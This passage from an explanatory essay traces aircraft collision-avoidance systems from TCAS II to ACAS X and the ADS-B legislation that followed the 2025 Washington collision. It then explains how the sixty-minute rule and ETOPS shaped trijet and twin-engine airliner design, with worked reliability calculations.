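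The American mandate had made TCAS II the world's collision-avoidance system, but other governments were quicker to require the improved software. The FAA had made an earlier version, 6.04a, compulsory by the end of 1994 to correct a potential safety problem, but it did not at first mandate version 7, according to another report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). Europe did, starting in 2000. A 1996 collision between a Saudi Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76 helped persuade ICAO to require an equivalent system worldwide from 2003. The FAA required version 7.0 in new installations from 2005 but let many older units stay in service.

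### Überlingen

In July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, 52 of them children. Both aircraft had TCAS II, and their units had coordinated correctly, issuing an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the freighter's. But a controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller.

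In the earlier example, if B's pilot descended alongside A's, the 200-foot gap between them would hardly change, and both could keep descending until they collided. A unit can get the aircraft out of this situation by reversing its advisory to the pilot who has been complying. Version 7.0 allowed reversals between two TCAS aircraft, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which version 7.0 failed to order one because the converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. A near collision in Japan in 2001 had also involved a pilot who maneuvered against the advisory.

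Version 7.1 detects this kind of chase and reverses the advice. It also fixed a second problem that reviews of other incidents had uncovered. To tell a pilot to climb or descend more slowly, version 7.0 announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots responded by climbing or descending faster. Version 7.1 replaced this with "Level off, level off". The new instruction requires a larger change than necessary, but pilots are unlikely to misunderstand it.

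In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's simulations, the changes reduced the risk ratio only from 1.61 to 1.59 percent when both pilots complied, but reduced it substantially in some of the other combinations of equipment and pilot response. This makes sense because a reversal matters most when a pilot responds incorrectly.

RTCA published the new standard in June 2008, almost six years after the collision, and the FAA did not expect units in service until 2010 or 2011. Europe later required version 7.1, while the FAA expected versions 6.04a and 7.0 to remain in use for the foreseeable future. Every new version therefore had to work with older ones. The mix of versions also limited what an airline could gain from upgrading. When two TCAS aircraft meet, only the unit with the lower Mode S address can start a reversal, and only if it has version 7.0 or later, so an airline with the latest software could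 still depend on another operator's older unit.

### TCAS III

Congress had expected a better system to follow TCAS II. The 1987 law required TCAS II units to be "upgradable" to the standards of TCAS III, which would also tell pilots to turn left or right. Engineers had already flown TCAS III prototypes, and two manufacturers were advertising their TCAS II units as upgradable.

But there was no full specification to upgrade to, and the chairman of the RTCA committee writing the standards did not expect one before 1992. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it inappropriate to require upgradability at that stage, partly because manufacturers' designs differed so much.

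Horizontal maneuvers also require much more accurate information about the other aircraft's direction. At five nautical miles, the 15-degree error that the TCAS II standard allowed is about 1.3 nautical miles to either side, too much to tell whether the other aircraft will pass on the left or right. Even an antenna accurate to 3 degrees could be off by about a quarter of a nautical mile. Vertical maneuvers avoid the problem because transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet or less, and the original TCAS II did not use direction when choosing a vertical maneuver.

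The FAA never required TCAS III, and its booklet on version 7.1 covers only TCAS I and II. This was probably in large part because direction was hard to measure. By the time satellite positions offered a way around that problem, airlines around the world had installed TCAS II.

### ACAS X and the new-design rule

The current candidate to replace TCAS II is ACAS X, a family of systems begun in the late 2000s. ACAS Xa is for airliners, and ACAS Xo adds modes for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

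TCAS II applies fixed rules to a single projected path. ACAS X allows for many possible paths, including sudden changes of altitude, and weighs them by probability. Its designers assign a cost to each undesirable event. A collision costs a great deal, while an unnecessary alert or a change of instruction costs much less. A computer then works out the expected cost of each possible advisory in each situation. The standard form of this calculation is

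$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *s* is the current situation, including the aircraft's positions and speeds, and *a* is a possible advisory, which may be none. The immediate cost is *c*, and *P* is the probability that the situation will change to *s′* a moment later. The last term assumes that the system will choose the lowest-cost advisory from then on. The designers do this calculation before any flight and store the results in a large table. The unit on the aircraft then looks up its situation and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. The Air Current describes the tables as products of machine learning, but the unit does not learn in flight.

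According to The Air Current, ACAS X on airplanes reduces nuisance alerts by 65 percent and the risk of a midair collision by 20 percent. These figures come from simulation because airlines have not flown the system in service. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 on simulated European encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

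If TCAS II leaves 10 percent of the original risk, the further 20 percent cut lowers that to 8 percent, a difference of 2 percentage points. For an airline with working TCAS II units, that is a modest return on replacing them. The reduction in nuisance alerts could matter more, because studies suggest that pilots are more likely to follow an advisory when they get fewer false ones.

Regulators have included ACAS X in their standards, but by early 2026 the FAA had still not certified a commercial version for airliners. The FAA issued technical standard orders for ACAS Xa and Xo in 2020, and in 2022 it stopped taking applications to certify new TCAS systems. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* set November 3, 2022, as the date from which the international standard would apply. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* lists both TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa as meeting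 Europe's requirement.

The designers kept ACAS Xa close to TCAS II because both will be in use for decades and pilots will move between aircraft fitted with each. ACAS Xa presents traffic in much the same way and suppresses resolution advisories below the same altitude. This makes the new system easier to introduce, but it also preserves a limitation of the old one.

Cam Morast, a product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS units, told AIN that airliners would not carry ACAS Xa until between 2035 and 2040. This is because the requirement applies only to airplanes with an entirely new type certificate. A new model approved by amending an old certificate can keep TCAS II. By contrast, the 1989 mandate was an operating rule, so it applied to airliners already in service.

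ACSS's own plans are consistent with Morast's estimate of the delay, though the company would benefit from an earlier mandate, which could give Morast a reason to overstate the delay to encourage Congress to act. ACSS appears to be the only major avionics company making this kind of equipment. It is working first on the versions for uncrewed aircraft and helicopters, which it hopes to certify in 2027 and around 2029 respectively, and it plans to certify ACAS Xa when airlines need it.

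### Waiting for everyone else to buy ADS-B In

ACAS X also depends on ADS-B In, which most airliners do not have. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their positions with ADS-B Out, but it has not required ADS-B In, the equipment that receives those broadcasts in the cockpit.

TCAS II can already make limited use of ADS-B. With an optional feature called hybrid surveillance, a unit tracks distant aircraft by receiving their broadcasts, which reduces radio traffic. It checks each broadcast position by interrogating the aircraft once a minute, or every ten seconds as the aircraft gets nearer. When the aircraft becomes a near threat in both distance and altitude, the unit goes back to interrogating it every second, so every TCAS advisory is still based on the unit's own measurements.

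Fabrice Kunzi, president of the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, was involved in the debate over the ADS-B Out mandate. He told AIN that officials had expected operators to buy ADS-B In voluntarily because its benefits were so large. Most did not. According to Kunzi, each airline waits for the others because American Airlines, for example, gains a lot from ADS-B In only once United, Delta and Southwest have it too.

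A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose ADS-B In would be worth *b* to an airline if all the others had it, and proportionally less if only a share *p* of them did. If the equipment costs *c*, the airline should buy it only when

$$p\,b > c$$

If the full benefit is three times the cost, no airline will equip until a third of the others have. Each would want to equip once enough others had, so a common deadline could leave every airline better off. This is a milder problem than a prisoner's dilemma, as Kunzi called it, because in a prisoner's dilemma each airline would prefer not to equip even if all the others had.

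The argument about waiting for others to equip applies more clearly to efficiency than to basic traffic awareness. A pilot with ADS-B In can see any aircraft that broadcasts its position, whether or not that aircraft can receive anything, so basic traffic awareness depends mainly on ADS-B Out, which is already compulsory. But an airline can use ADS-B In to space its arrivals more closely only if enough of the traffic arriving at its airports has the equipment, which is easier at an airport where it operates most of the flights. In a two-year FAA evaluation at Dallas–Fort Worth, American Airlines used ADS-B In to reduce the average spacing between arrivals by 12 seconds. Morast said that this allowed four or five more landings per hour on each runway and saved 490,000 pounds of fuel in the first year.

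Airlines also have more ordinary reasons to hold back. In a survey of 100 American airline leaders by Acron Aviation, ACSS's parent company, the most common barrier to investment was cost (38 percent), followed by competing priorities (33 percent) and the lack of a mandate (26 percent). A third of respondents did not understand the difference between ADS-B In and ADS-B Out. Still, 47 percent said their airlines had equipped part of their fleets. Acron sells this equipment and so has an interest in the results, but they suggest that Kunzi's waiting game is only part of the explanation.

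### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It gave the crew a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before impact. It did not issue a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend, because the aircraft were about 300 feet up and TCAS II suppresses those advisories below about 1,000 feet.

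The NTSB traced that limit to the technology of the 1970s and 1980s, when a transponder could not indicate whether an aircraft was in the air or on the ground. Without the limit, TCAS might have directed a landing crew to avoid an airplane waiting to take off. Mode S transponders now report this, but nobody had lowered the limit.

Better transponders do not remove every reason for a minimum advisory height. A pilot descending at 1,500 feet per minute from 300 feet would hit the ground in 12 seconds, so the only safe advisory at that height would be to climb, and a landing airliner may not be able to climb quickly enough. If ACAS Xa gave advisories at lower heights than TCAS II, pilots who flew with both would also have to remember which one they had. Experts at the NTSB's hearing generally thought that ACAS Xa might be better at picking out real threats near the ground, but that would not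 solve these other problems.

The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system, and it was not broadcasting its position. The military could switch off ADS-B Out under an exemption for sensitive government missions. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the Army had done so for this flight because of security concerns, although it was a training flight. Investigators also found that the helicopter's ADS-B Out was not working, so trying to turn it on would have made no difference. The crew is believed to have had tablets that could show ADS-B traffic, but the Army trained crews not to look at them while flying low.

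NTSB investigators calculated that ACAS X on the helicopter would have alerted its pilots 73 seconds before the collision, leaving them plenty of time to act. But the standard for the helicopter version of ACAS X was not yet finished. NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy has said ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision. This seems plausible for the helicopter, since its crew could have received the jet's broadcasts. The jet's crew would have needed another source for the helicopter's position, such as radar data relayed from the ground, so the military exemption matters as much as the receivers.

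The NTSB made 50 recommendations. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, on every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. It recommended ACAS X for all newly built aircraft subject to the TCAS rules, whatever the age of their type certificates, and as a retrofit for existing ones. It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories at lower altitudes. It wanted traffic advisories to tell the crew where to look, instead of just repeating "Traffic". It also recommended requiring ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the ACAS Xr standard was ready.

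### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

Congress took up the recommendations in two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act focused on ADS-B In. Vertical Aviation International's *ROTOR Act advances following bipartisan committee approval* (2025) describes the version that left committee in October 2025. It would give the FAA two years to issue a rule and require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on all crewed aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is required. The bill called for only an action plan on ACAS X, and it also restricted the military exemption. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passage of ROTOR Act a Key Step for Aviation Safety* announced that the White House supported it.

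That same month, Homendy opposed a provision on military flights around Washington in the annual defense bill. According to Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate*, she warned congressional leaders that it would undo safety improvements made there since the crash. The ROTOR Act would have removed parts of that provision.

On February 24, 2026, the ROTOR Act fell one vote short in the House, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The House passed its own ALERT Act in April. In the form The Air Current described before the vote, the ALERT Act was broader than the ROTOR Act but required fewer types of civil aircraft, and no military aircraft, to be able to receive ADS-B broadcasts. It went further on collision avoidance, with partial steps toward the NTSB's recommendations on ACAS X and a study of the altitude below which ACAS Xa suppresses advisories. The NTSB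 and the victims' families backed the ROTOR Act.

On December 7, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate committees announced a compromise under the ROTOR name. Aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, including military ones, would need ADS-B In by December 31, 2031. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that larger aircraft would need a system built into the cockpit, while some others could use portable devices. Some operators could ask for up to two more years to install built-in systems. The military could no longer use its exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights or flights carrying other federal officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that the FAA would have to review exceptions every year and that auditors would check how agencies used them.

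IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reported on December 8, 2026, that Congress had not yet passed the agreement and that the legislative text was still to come. Lawmakers expected to include it in a large year-end package, possibly a government funding bill. Once it passes, the FAA will have a year to propose the equipment rule.

Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that the compromise directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X. A plan does not oblige any airline to install the system. Cost may have been one reason Congress did not require installation, since a system that gives pilots instructions costs at least ten times as much as one that only shows traffic or sounds an alert. The ADS-B In mandate would put one necessary component of ACAS X into airliners. But unless the FAA requires ACAS Xa in existing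 designs, airlines can keep flying with TCAS II, and Morast's estimate of 2035 to 2040 still looks reasonable.

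## The sixty-minute rule and the three-engine airliner

The sixty-minute rule only limited where airlines could fly airliners with few engines, whereas Congress named the collision-avoidance system that airlines had to install. The rule could still influence design, because an airline buys an airliner for particular routes. If a rule closes some of those routes to twin-engine airliners, a twin is worth less to that airline, however cheaply it flies the others. A manufacturer can rarely afford to develop both two-engine and four-engine versions of the same airliner, so it builds the version that enough customers will buy.

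The rule could shape aircraft design only if twins could otherwise fly the routes it closed. In 1953 they generally could not, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rule. The two-engine propeller airliners of the time lacked the range for ocean crossings, so the rule had little effect on their owners.

### One hour on the remaining engine

Before the FAA existed, the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the American safety rules for airlines. Its *Scheduled Interstate Air Carrier Certification and Operation Rules* (1956) contains the rule as it stood at the end of 1955. An airline could not carry passengers in a two- or three-engine airplane on a route that went more than one hour from an adequate airport. The hour meant flying time in still air at normal cruising speed with one engine stopped. The government could set a longer or shorter distance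 if the terrain, the type of operation or the airplane's performance justified it.

Because the limit is a time, a faster aircraft may fly further from an airport. A jet that flies at 400 knots with one engine stopped can fly straight between two airports up to 800 nautical miles apart. If they are further apart, the airline has to find a route that passes closer to other airports or use an aircraft with more engines.

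Similar limits had existed since 1936, when airlines flying piston twins had to show there was a landing field at least every 100 miles. By 1945 the limit for two- and three-engine airplanes was 45 minutes at normal cruising speed. The 1953 rule allowed 60 minutes, but at the slower speed with an engine stopped. For an aircraft that loses a quarter of its speed with an engine out, the two limits are the same distance.

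### The piston-engine arithmetic

Piston engines failed often. Boeing's four-engine Stratocruiser was nicknamed "the Boeing trimotor", and Air & Space's *Old Faithful* reports that engine and propeller problems forced three Stratocruisers down in the water. One Lockheed Constellation had five engine failures on a single round trip across the North Atlantic.

In 1952 a piston engine failed about once every 4,000 flight hours. DeSantis reports that a double failure happened once every 8 million hours, without showing how the two figures are connected. A one-hour diversion connects them. With two engines, one or the other fails every 2,000 hours. The pilot then has to fly for up to an hour on the remaining engine, which has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing in that time, and 2,000 × 4,000 is 8 million. If each engine fails at a rate of *λ* per hour and the diversion takes *T* hours,

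$$\text{double failures per flight hour} = 2\lambda \times \lambda T = 2\lambda^2 T$$

A fleet of 200 twin-engine airliners, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would fly 500,000 hours a year in total and average one double engine failure every 16 years.

This calculation overstates the risk by treating every failure as happening a full hour from an airport, and understates it by assuming that the remaining engine keeps the same failure rate when it has to work harder than usual. Its most important assumption is that the two failures are independent. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. If one engine failure in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, those shared causes alone would produce a double failure every 2 million hours, four times as often as coincidence does. A one-hour limit doesn't help if both engines stop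 together, because the aircraft can only glide.

If engine failures are independent, the risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the failure rate. Tripling the diversion time triples the risk, while making the engines ten times as reliable cuts it to a hundredth. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) squares the engine failure rate for the same reason. A fixed one-hour limit would therefore look much too strict if engines became much more reliable.

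Extra engines make it more likely that two will fail, but they can keep the aircraft flying afterwards. By the same reasoning, an aircraft with three engines would lose two of them within an hour about once every 2.7 million flight hours, and one with four engines about once every 1.3 million. To check that an aircraft could keep flying, the Board had a separate rule that a four-engine airplane could go more than 90 minutes from a landing area, measured at normal speed with all engines running, only if it took off light enough to climb with two engines stopped. Piston engines also became less reliable as they became more powerful, which was another reason to prefer four small ones to two large ones.

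Jets changed this because their engines were simpler and more reliable, and did not fail more often as they grew more powerful. In 1958 the FAA required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, and by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours.

### Why Boeing gave the 727 three engines

After the four-engine Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 entered service in 1958 and 1959, airlines wanted a smaller jet for shorter routes. About half of Boeing's potential customers wanted two engines, for lower operating costs, and half wanted four, for better performance. Airscape's *727 departures* (2016) describes a Boeing study of shorter routes, which found that a three-engine jet would cost 8 percent less to operate than a four-engine one and still meet the takeoff and landing requirements. Four engines were therefore unnecessary, but a two-engine jet should have cost even less to operate.

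One obstacle to a twin-engine design was the requirement that an aircraft keep climbing if an engine fails on takeoff. A twin must do this on one engine, while a three-engine aircraft still has two, so at the same weight each of the twin's engines needs to be roughly twice as powerful. The requirement is hardest to meet at high airports such as Denver, where United Airlines had a hub, because engines produce less thrust in thin air. According to AirVectors' *The Boeing 727 & 757*, no two engines then available could get an aircraft of the desired size off the ground.

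The other obstacle was the weather. Twins could not take off unless the cloud ceiling was at least 300 feet and visibility at least a mile, while four-engine airplanes needed only 100 feet and half a mile. "The two-engine airplane will obviously have disadvantages against the four," said Bob Rummel, TWA's vice president for engineering. Boeing compared a year of New York weather with the times of 11,041 scheduled departures by one airline, to work out how much less reliable a twin's schedule would be.

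A third engine would avoid the weather penalty only if the FAA treated the 727 like a four-engine airplane, and the FAA had not yet decided which rules would apply. In 1960 an FAA official wrote that the agency would put a three-engine airplane with the 727's characteristics in the same category as a four-engine one for takeoff weather limits. Boeing decided to go ahead with the 727 that year.

It still had to persuade airlines that three engines were enough. One potential customer said, "You've got a dead horse unless it has four engines." Boeing put the chance of an engine shutdown at 1 in 1,600 for the 727, compared with 1 in 450 for the piston-engine DC-6, and the chance of two independent shutdowns at 1 in 7.7 million. These figures agree if the 1 in 1,600 is the chance that any of the three engines shuts down on a flight. Each engine then has a 1 in 4,800 chance, and there are three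 possible pairs:

$$3 \times \left(\frac{1}{4{,}800}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{7{,}700{,}000}$$

The 727 could also keep flying on one engine. Boeing sold 1,831 of them by the time production ended in 1984.

### How much the sixty-minute rule contributed

A common explanation of the 727's design gives the sixty-minute rule a larger role. Northwest Airlines History's *Boeing 727-100* says that American Airlines wanted two engines for economy, United wanted enough power to operate from Denver, and Eastern Air Lines could not use a twin-engine plane because some of its routes to the Caribbean and Florida went more than 60 minutes from land.

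The rule also covered three-engine airplanes, which is a problem for the explanation of Eastern's position. When Boeing chose the design, a third engine gave it no legal advantage over a twin on those routes. The FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, did not propose changing this until July 1963, five months after the 727's first flight. Its *Operation of Three-Engine Airplanes* (1964) exempted three-engine jets from the rule, effective April 10, 1964. By then the 727 had been in airline service for about ten weeks, and the agency had deliberately waited for flight experience with such an aircraft. Boeing and Eastern may have expected an exemption, or hoped that the agency would use its power to vary the limit, but they could not have been sure of either.

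The table separates the rules that affected the choice.

| Rule | Two engines | Three engines | Four engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb after an engine fails | One engine must be enough | Two engines must be enough | Three engines must be enough |
| Minimum weather for takeoff | 300-foot ceiling, one mile visibility | Same as four engines, by the FAA's 1960 letter | 100-foot ceiling, half a mile visibility |
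| Sixty-minute rule | Applied | Applied until April 1964 | Did not apply |
| 90-minute rule for jets | Could not go further | Could go further if able to climb with two engines stopped | Could go further if able to climb with two engines stopped |

The climb and weather rules were probably much more important to the 727 than the sixty-minute rule. They affected a twin at every airport, including those on routes entirely over land. The FAA settled the weather question in Boeing's favor in the same year that Boeing committed to the design. Of the three rules, only the climb requirement was a condition of the type certificate, while the weather and sixty-minute rules were operating limits.

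On its own, the sixty-minute rule closed to two-engine jets only the routes between its limit and the 90-minute limit in the last row. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Special Civil Air Regulation; Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1962) points out that the 90-minute rule "automatically" kept twins off longer routes, since a twin with two engines stopped cannot climb. Even if the agency had abolished the sixty-minute rule, a two-engine jet would still have had to stay within 90 minutes of an airport.

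The manufacturers' trade association also asked the agency to loosen the 90-minute rule by raising the limit to 128 minutes and assuming that the second engine failed half an hour after the first, instead of at the same time. The agency refused because it thought the changes would reduce safety.

### What the exemption required

The Federal Aviation Agency's *Operation of Three-engine Airplanes* (1963) proposed giving three-engine airplanes several of the freedoms that four-engine ones had, on the grounds that a three-engine jet could fly with two engines stopped and that losing one did not leave it dependent on a single engine. After an engine failure, for example, the pilot could continue past the nearest suitable airport. In return, three-engine airplanes would have to meet the same kind of two-engines-out climb requirement on long routes as four-engine ones.

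Pilots also had to practice landing with two of the three engines out. Airlines and manufacturers objected that jet engines were too reliable to justify this and that practicing it was risky. The agency kept the requirement because better reliability made engine failures less likely but did not rule them out, and because it believed pilots should be able to fly an aircraft in any condition it was certificated to fly in.

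The final exemption covered only jets. The agency had proposed to include three-engine piston airplanes, but dropped them because nobody was making them or expected to.

### Larger trijets, and a looser rule abroad

The 727's success encouraged McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed to build much larger three-engine airliners. The DC-10 entered service in 1971 and the L-1011 in 1972. Both were wide-body jets, with two aisles, and cost less to operate than the four-engine Boeing 747. They also carried fewer passengers, so airlines could fly them profitably on routes that could not fill a 747.

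The sixty-minute rule gave these aircraft a clearer advantage than it had given the 727, because by the time airlines ordered them, a third engine exempted an American airliner from the limit. A third engine also let an aircraft lift more fuel and passengers than one with two engines of similar power.

Airbus, a new European manufacturer, chose two engines for its first wide-body, the A300, which it delivered to Air France in 1974. The A300 normally had 267 seats, was about as comfortable as the DC-10 and cost less to operate. Many countries outside the United States also let it fly under a looser rule.

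In 1953, ICAO recommended a limit of 90 minutes, which bound airlines only where a country adopted it. Like the American 90-minute rule, the limit was based on cruising speed with all engines running, so it allowed roughly twice the distance of the sixty-minute rule. Aircraft could exceed the limit if they met certain performance requirements with two engines stopped, which twins could not do. Regulators commonly read the recommendation as permission for twins to fly up to the limit, although an ICAO representative wrote in 1984 that its drafters never had twins in mind.

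In 1976 foreign airlines began using the 90-minute limit to fly A300s over the Indian Ocean, the Bay of Bengal and the North Atlantic. This is the best evidence that the American rule had become a real constraint, because they were flying a twin-engine airliner on ocean routes of a kind that American airlines could fly only with three or four engines. Even with the looser rule, Airbus struggled to sell the A300 at first.

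Eastern agreed to buy several A300s in 1977. Its president, the former astronaut Frank Borman, asked the FAA to extend the limit to at least 75 minutes, citing ICAO's 90-minute limit. The FAA agreed to 75 minutes for particular routes, which let Eastern fly A300s between New York and San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Air Florida fly two-engine Boeing 737s between New York and Port-au-Prince, Haiti.

The FAA did this using its power to vary the limit, which had been part of the rule since the 1950s. It would use the same power from 1985 to approve much longer flights. Before approving the exceptions, it evaluated the area, the airplanes and the airlines. The western Atlantic and Caribbean had many airports, reliable communications and air traffic control, and generally stable weather. The extra 15 minutes increased the permitted distance from an airport by a quarter, but only in that region. An American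 airline flying an A300 to Europe still had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport.

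## How two-engine airliners earned the right to cross oceans

Boeing wanted to sell airlines the 767, a two-engine wide-body that entered service in 1982, for routes to Europe. The FAA's 1977 exceptions did not cover those routes. DeSantis puts the cost of a flight from St. Louis to Paris at $56,000 for a 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 for a 767 with 190. The cost per passenger was about the same, but the airline had to sell only about half as many tickets on the 767.

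Boeing first had to persuade the FAA to relax the sixty-minute rule. When Dick Taylor, a Boeing vice president, raised the subject in the early 1980s, FAA Administrator Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

### Helms's objection

In 1983 Helms explained that the chief issue was how much a twin's remaining engine would have to do after the other failed, rather than how reliable the engines were. He described an engine that bursts and damages the aircraft, forcing the pilots down to between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where ice builds up fastest. The remaining engine then has to keep the aircraft in the air, drive the generators and hydraulic pumps, and supply the hot air that keeps ice off the wings. The more these systems draw from the engine, the less thrust it can produce. On a three-engine airliner, two engines would still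 share the work. Helms thought that even sixty minutes might be too long for a twin.

Boeing could not answer this with statistics about engine failures, because Helms was asking whether the aircraft would reach an airport if the second engine kept running. In a paper to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London in late 1983, Taylor accepted the concern and proposed changes to the aircraft. They included backup sources of electrical and hydraulic power, ice protection that worked on one engine, and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold to last through a diversion. Taylor also proposed that mechanics replace parts at fixed intervals, before the parts failed.

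Helms left the FAA in January 1984. By then, DeSantis reports, the extra electrical power and the fire suppression had reportedly won him over.

### What had to be designed in

Each engine on a twin drives a generator, so an engine failure also halves the normal electrical supply. In 1984 Boeing tested a 767 with two additional generators, one on the auxiliary power unit (a small turbine in the tail) and one driven by a hydraulic motor. The FAA required at least three independent generators, so a twin flying on one engine would still have a spare.

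If an aircraft relied on its auxiliary power unit as one of the three, the unit had to start after several hours in the cold at high altitude and then run reliably for the rest of the flight. The manufacturer also had to show that the aircraft could complete a diversion in icing conditions.

The cargo fire requirement had little to do with the number of engines. Airliners suppress fires in the hold with Halon gas, which eventually runs out. The FAA required enough for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes for approach and landing, or 195 minutes under a three-hour limit. Equipping a 767 for three hours cost about $20,000. As late as 2003, many four-engine 747s carried only enough Halon for 90 minutes.

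Counting generators is a crude way to specify reliability. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Air Carrier Operations Issues* (2000) set up a working group to turn the ETOPS conditions into permanent rules, and some of its members objected to a fixed number. They asked whether three generators that each fail once in 20,000 hours are better or worse than four that each fail once in 3,000. If the failures are independent, the answer on a ten-hour flight is almost exactly a tie:

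$$\left(\frac{10}{20{,}000}\right)^3 \approx \left(\frac{10}{3{,}000}\right)^4 \approx \frac{1.2}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The working group kept the minimum anyway. Airlines may depart with certain equipment out of order, and some members feared that without a number in the rule, these allowances would gradually remove the backups. A manufacturer therefore had to meet both a design standard (at least three generators) and a performance standard (a total loss of power must be extremely improbable).

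### 120 minutes

The FAA issued draft conditions in July 1984 and the final version, an advisory circular, in June 1985. The circular kept the sixty-minute rule but set out what airlines had to show before the FAA would use its existing power to grant exceptions, now for up to 120 minutes on one engine. Foreign twins could already fly about as far under ICAO's 90-minute recommendation, which was measured with both engines running.

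An airline could fly these routes only if the aircraft and the airline both had approval. The manufacturer obtained the aircraft's approval, which covered one combination of airframe and engine, so a 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines and one with General Electric engines needed separate approvals. The FAA checked the design and then examined the combination's service record, normally at least 250,000 engine hours. It looked for the cause of every in-flight shutdown and listed the corrections that airlines had to make. The limit was about one shutdown per 20,000 engine hours (0.05 per 1,000), a fifth of the rate at which piston engines had failed in 1952.

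To get its own approval, the airline needed 12 consecutive months of experience with the same combination, as well as suitable maintenance, training and flight planning. An airline that wanted only 75 minutes needed no minimum experience.

TWA began flying under the draft conditions before the final circular came out. On February 1, 1985, one of its 767s flew from Boston to Paris with a 75-minute limit and eleven FAA representatives on board watching the engine readings. As it neared Ireland, another pilot radioed to ask whether both engines were still running.

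The 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, 7,000 less than the three-engine L-1011 that usually flew the route. The extra 15 minutes shortened the trip by only 76 nautical miles, so most of the saving came from using a smaller aircraft with fewer engines. Twins could already cross the North Atlantic if they detoured to stay near airports such as those in Greenland and Iceland. An El Al 767 had flown from Montreal to Tel Aviv within the sixty-minute limit in March 1984. Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes a later TWA flight, from St. Louis to Frankfurt in May 1985, as the first that did not have to detour.

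From May 1985 through December 1986, airlines made about 13,000 ETOPS flights in 767s. Boeing counted 25 incidents involving major systems, and in 21 of them the aircraft turned back or diverted. Only six of the incidents happened more than an hour from an airport.

### 180 minutes

A limit of 120 minutes still ruled out flights from the mainland United States to Hawaii, so manufacturers and airlines soon asked for 180. They also argued that a longer limit would give pilots a choice of airports in an emergency, including some with better weather.

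A study that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1987 criticized the agency for measuring the limit in still air, since a strong headwind could make a diversion at least 20 percent longer. It also criticized the FAA for not requiring airlines to practice diversions on one engine, which meant that a crew might fly its first one with passengers on board. The FAA refused a pilots' union's request for the study but released it a year later.

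The wind problem looks worst for cargo fires. A 180-minute diversion that takes 20 percent longer lasts 216 minutes, but the Halon lasts only 195. The FAA's working group later answered that a cargo fire and an engine failure are unlikely to happen together, so the crew would normally have both engines and could fly faster. If losing one engine cuts an aircraft's speed by a quarter, a diversion that takes 180 minutes on one engine would take 135 minutes on two, or 162 with the same 20 percent delay.

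In December 1988 the FAA issued a revised circular that allowed diversion times of up to 180 minutes. The shutdown rate had to be no more than 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. Besides the usual engine hours, the aircraft normally needed a year of service at 120 minutes, and the airline needed its own year at 120 minutes. American Airlines, whose 767-200s had a shutdown rate of 0.019, received the first approval in 1989.

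### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose that each engine shuts down at exactly the 180-minute limit of 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 times per hour. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 4 in 10,000. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

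$$0.0004 \times 0.00006 = 0.000000024$$

This is 2.4 in 100 million, or one flight in about 42 million. Defense Daily quotes the statistician Pierre Sprey's figure of 1.92 in 100 million, which matches the same calculation for an eight-hour flight. The true figure should be lower still, because an aircraft is three hours from an airport for only a small part of the trip, if at all.

At the 120-minute stage, with a shutdown rate of 0.05, the same calculation gives 10 in 100 million. The FAA therefore allowed diversions 50 percent longer while reducing the calculated risk by about three-quarters.

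As with piston engines, the calculation understates the risk if a single cause can stop both engines. If one shutdown in 1,000 had such a cause, the risk from shared causes alone would be 0.0004 × 0.001, or 40 in 100 million. This is about 17 times the risk from independent failures, and making the engines more reliable would reduce it only if the improvement also removed the shared causes.

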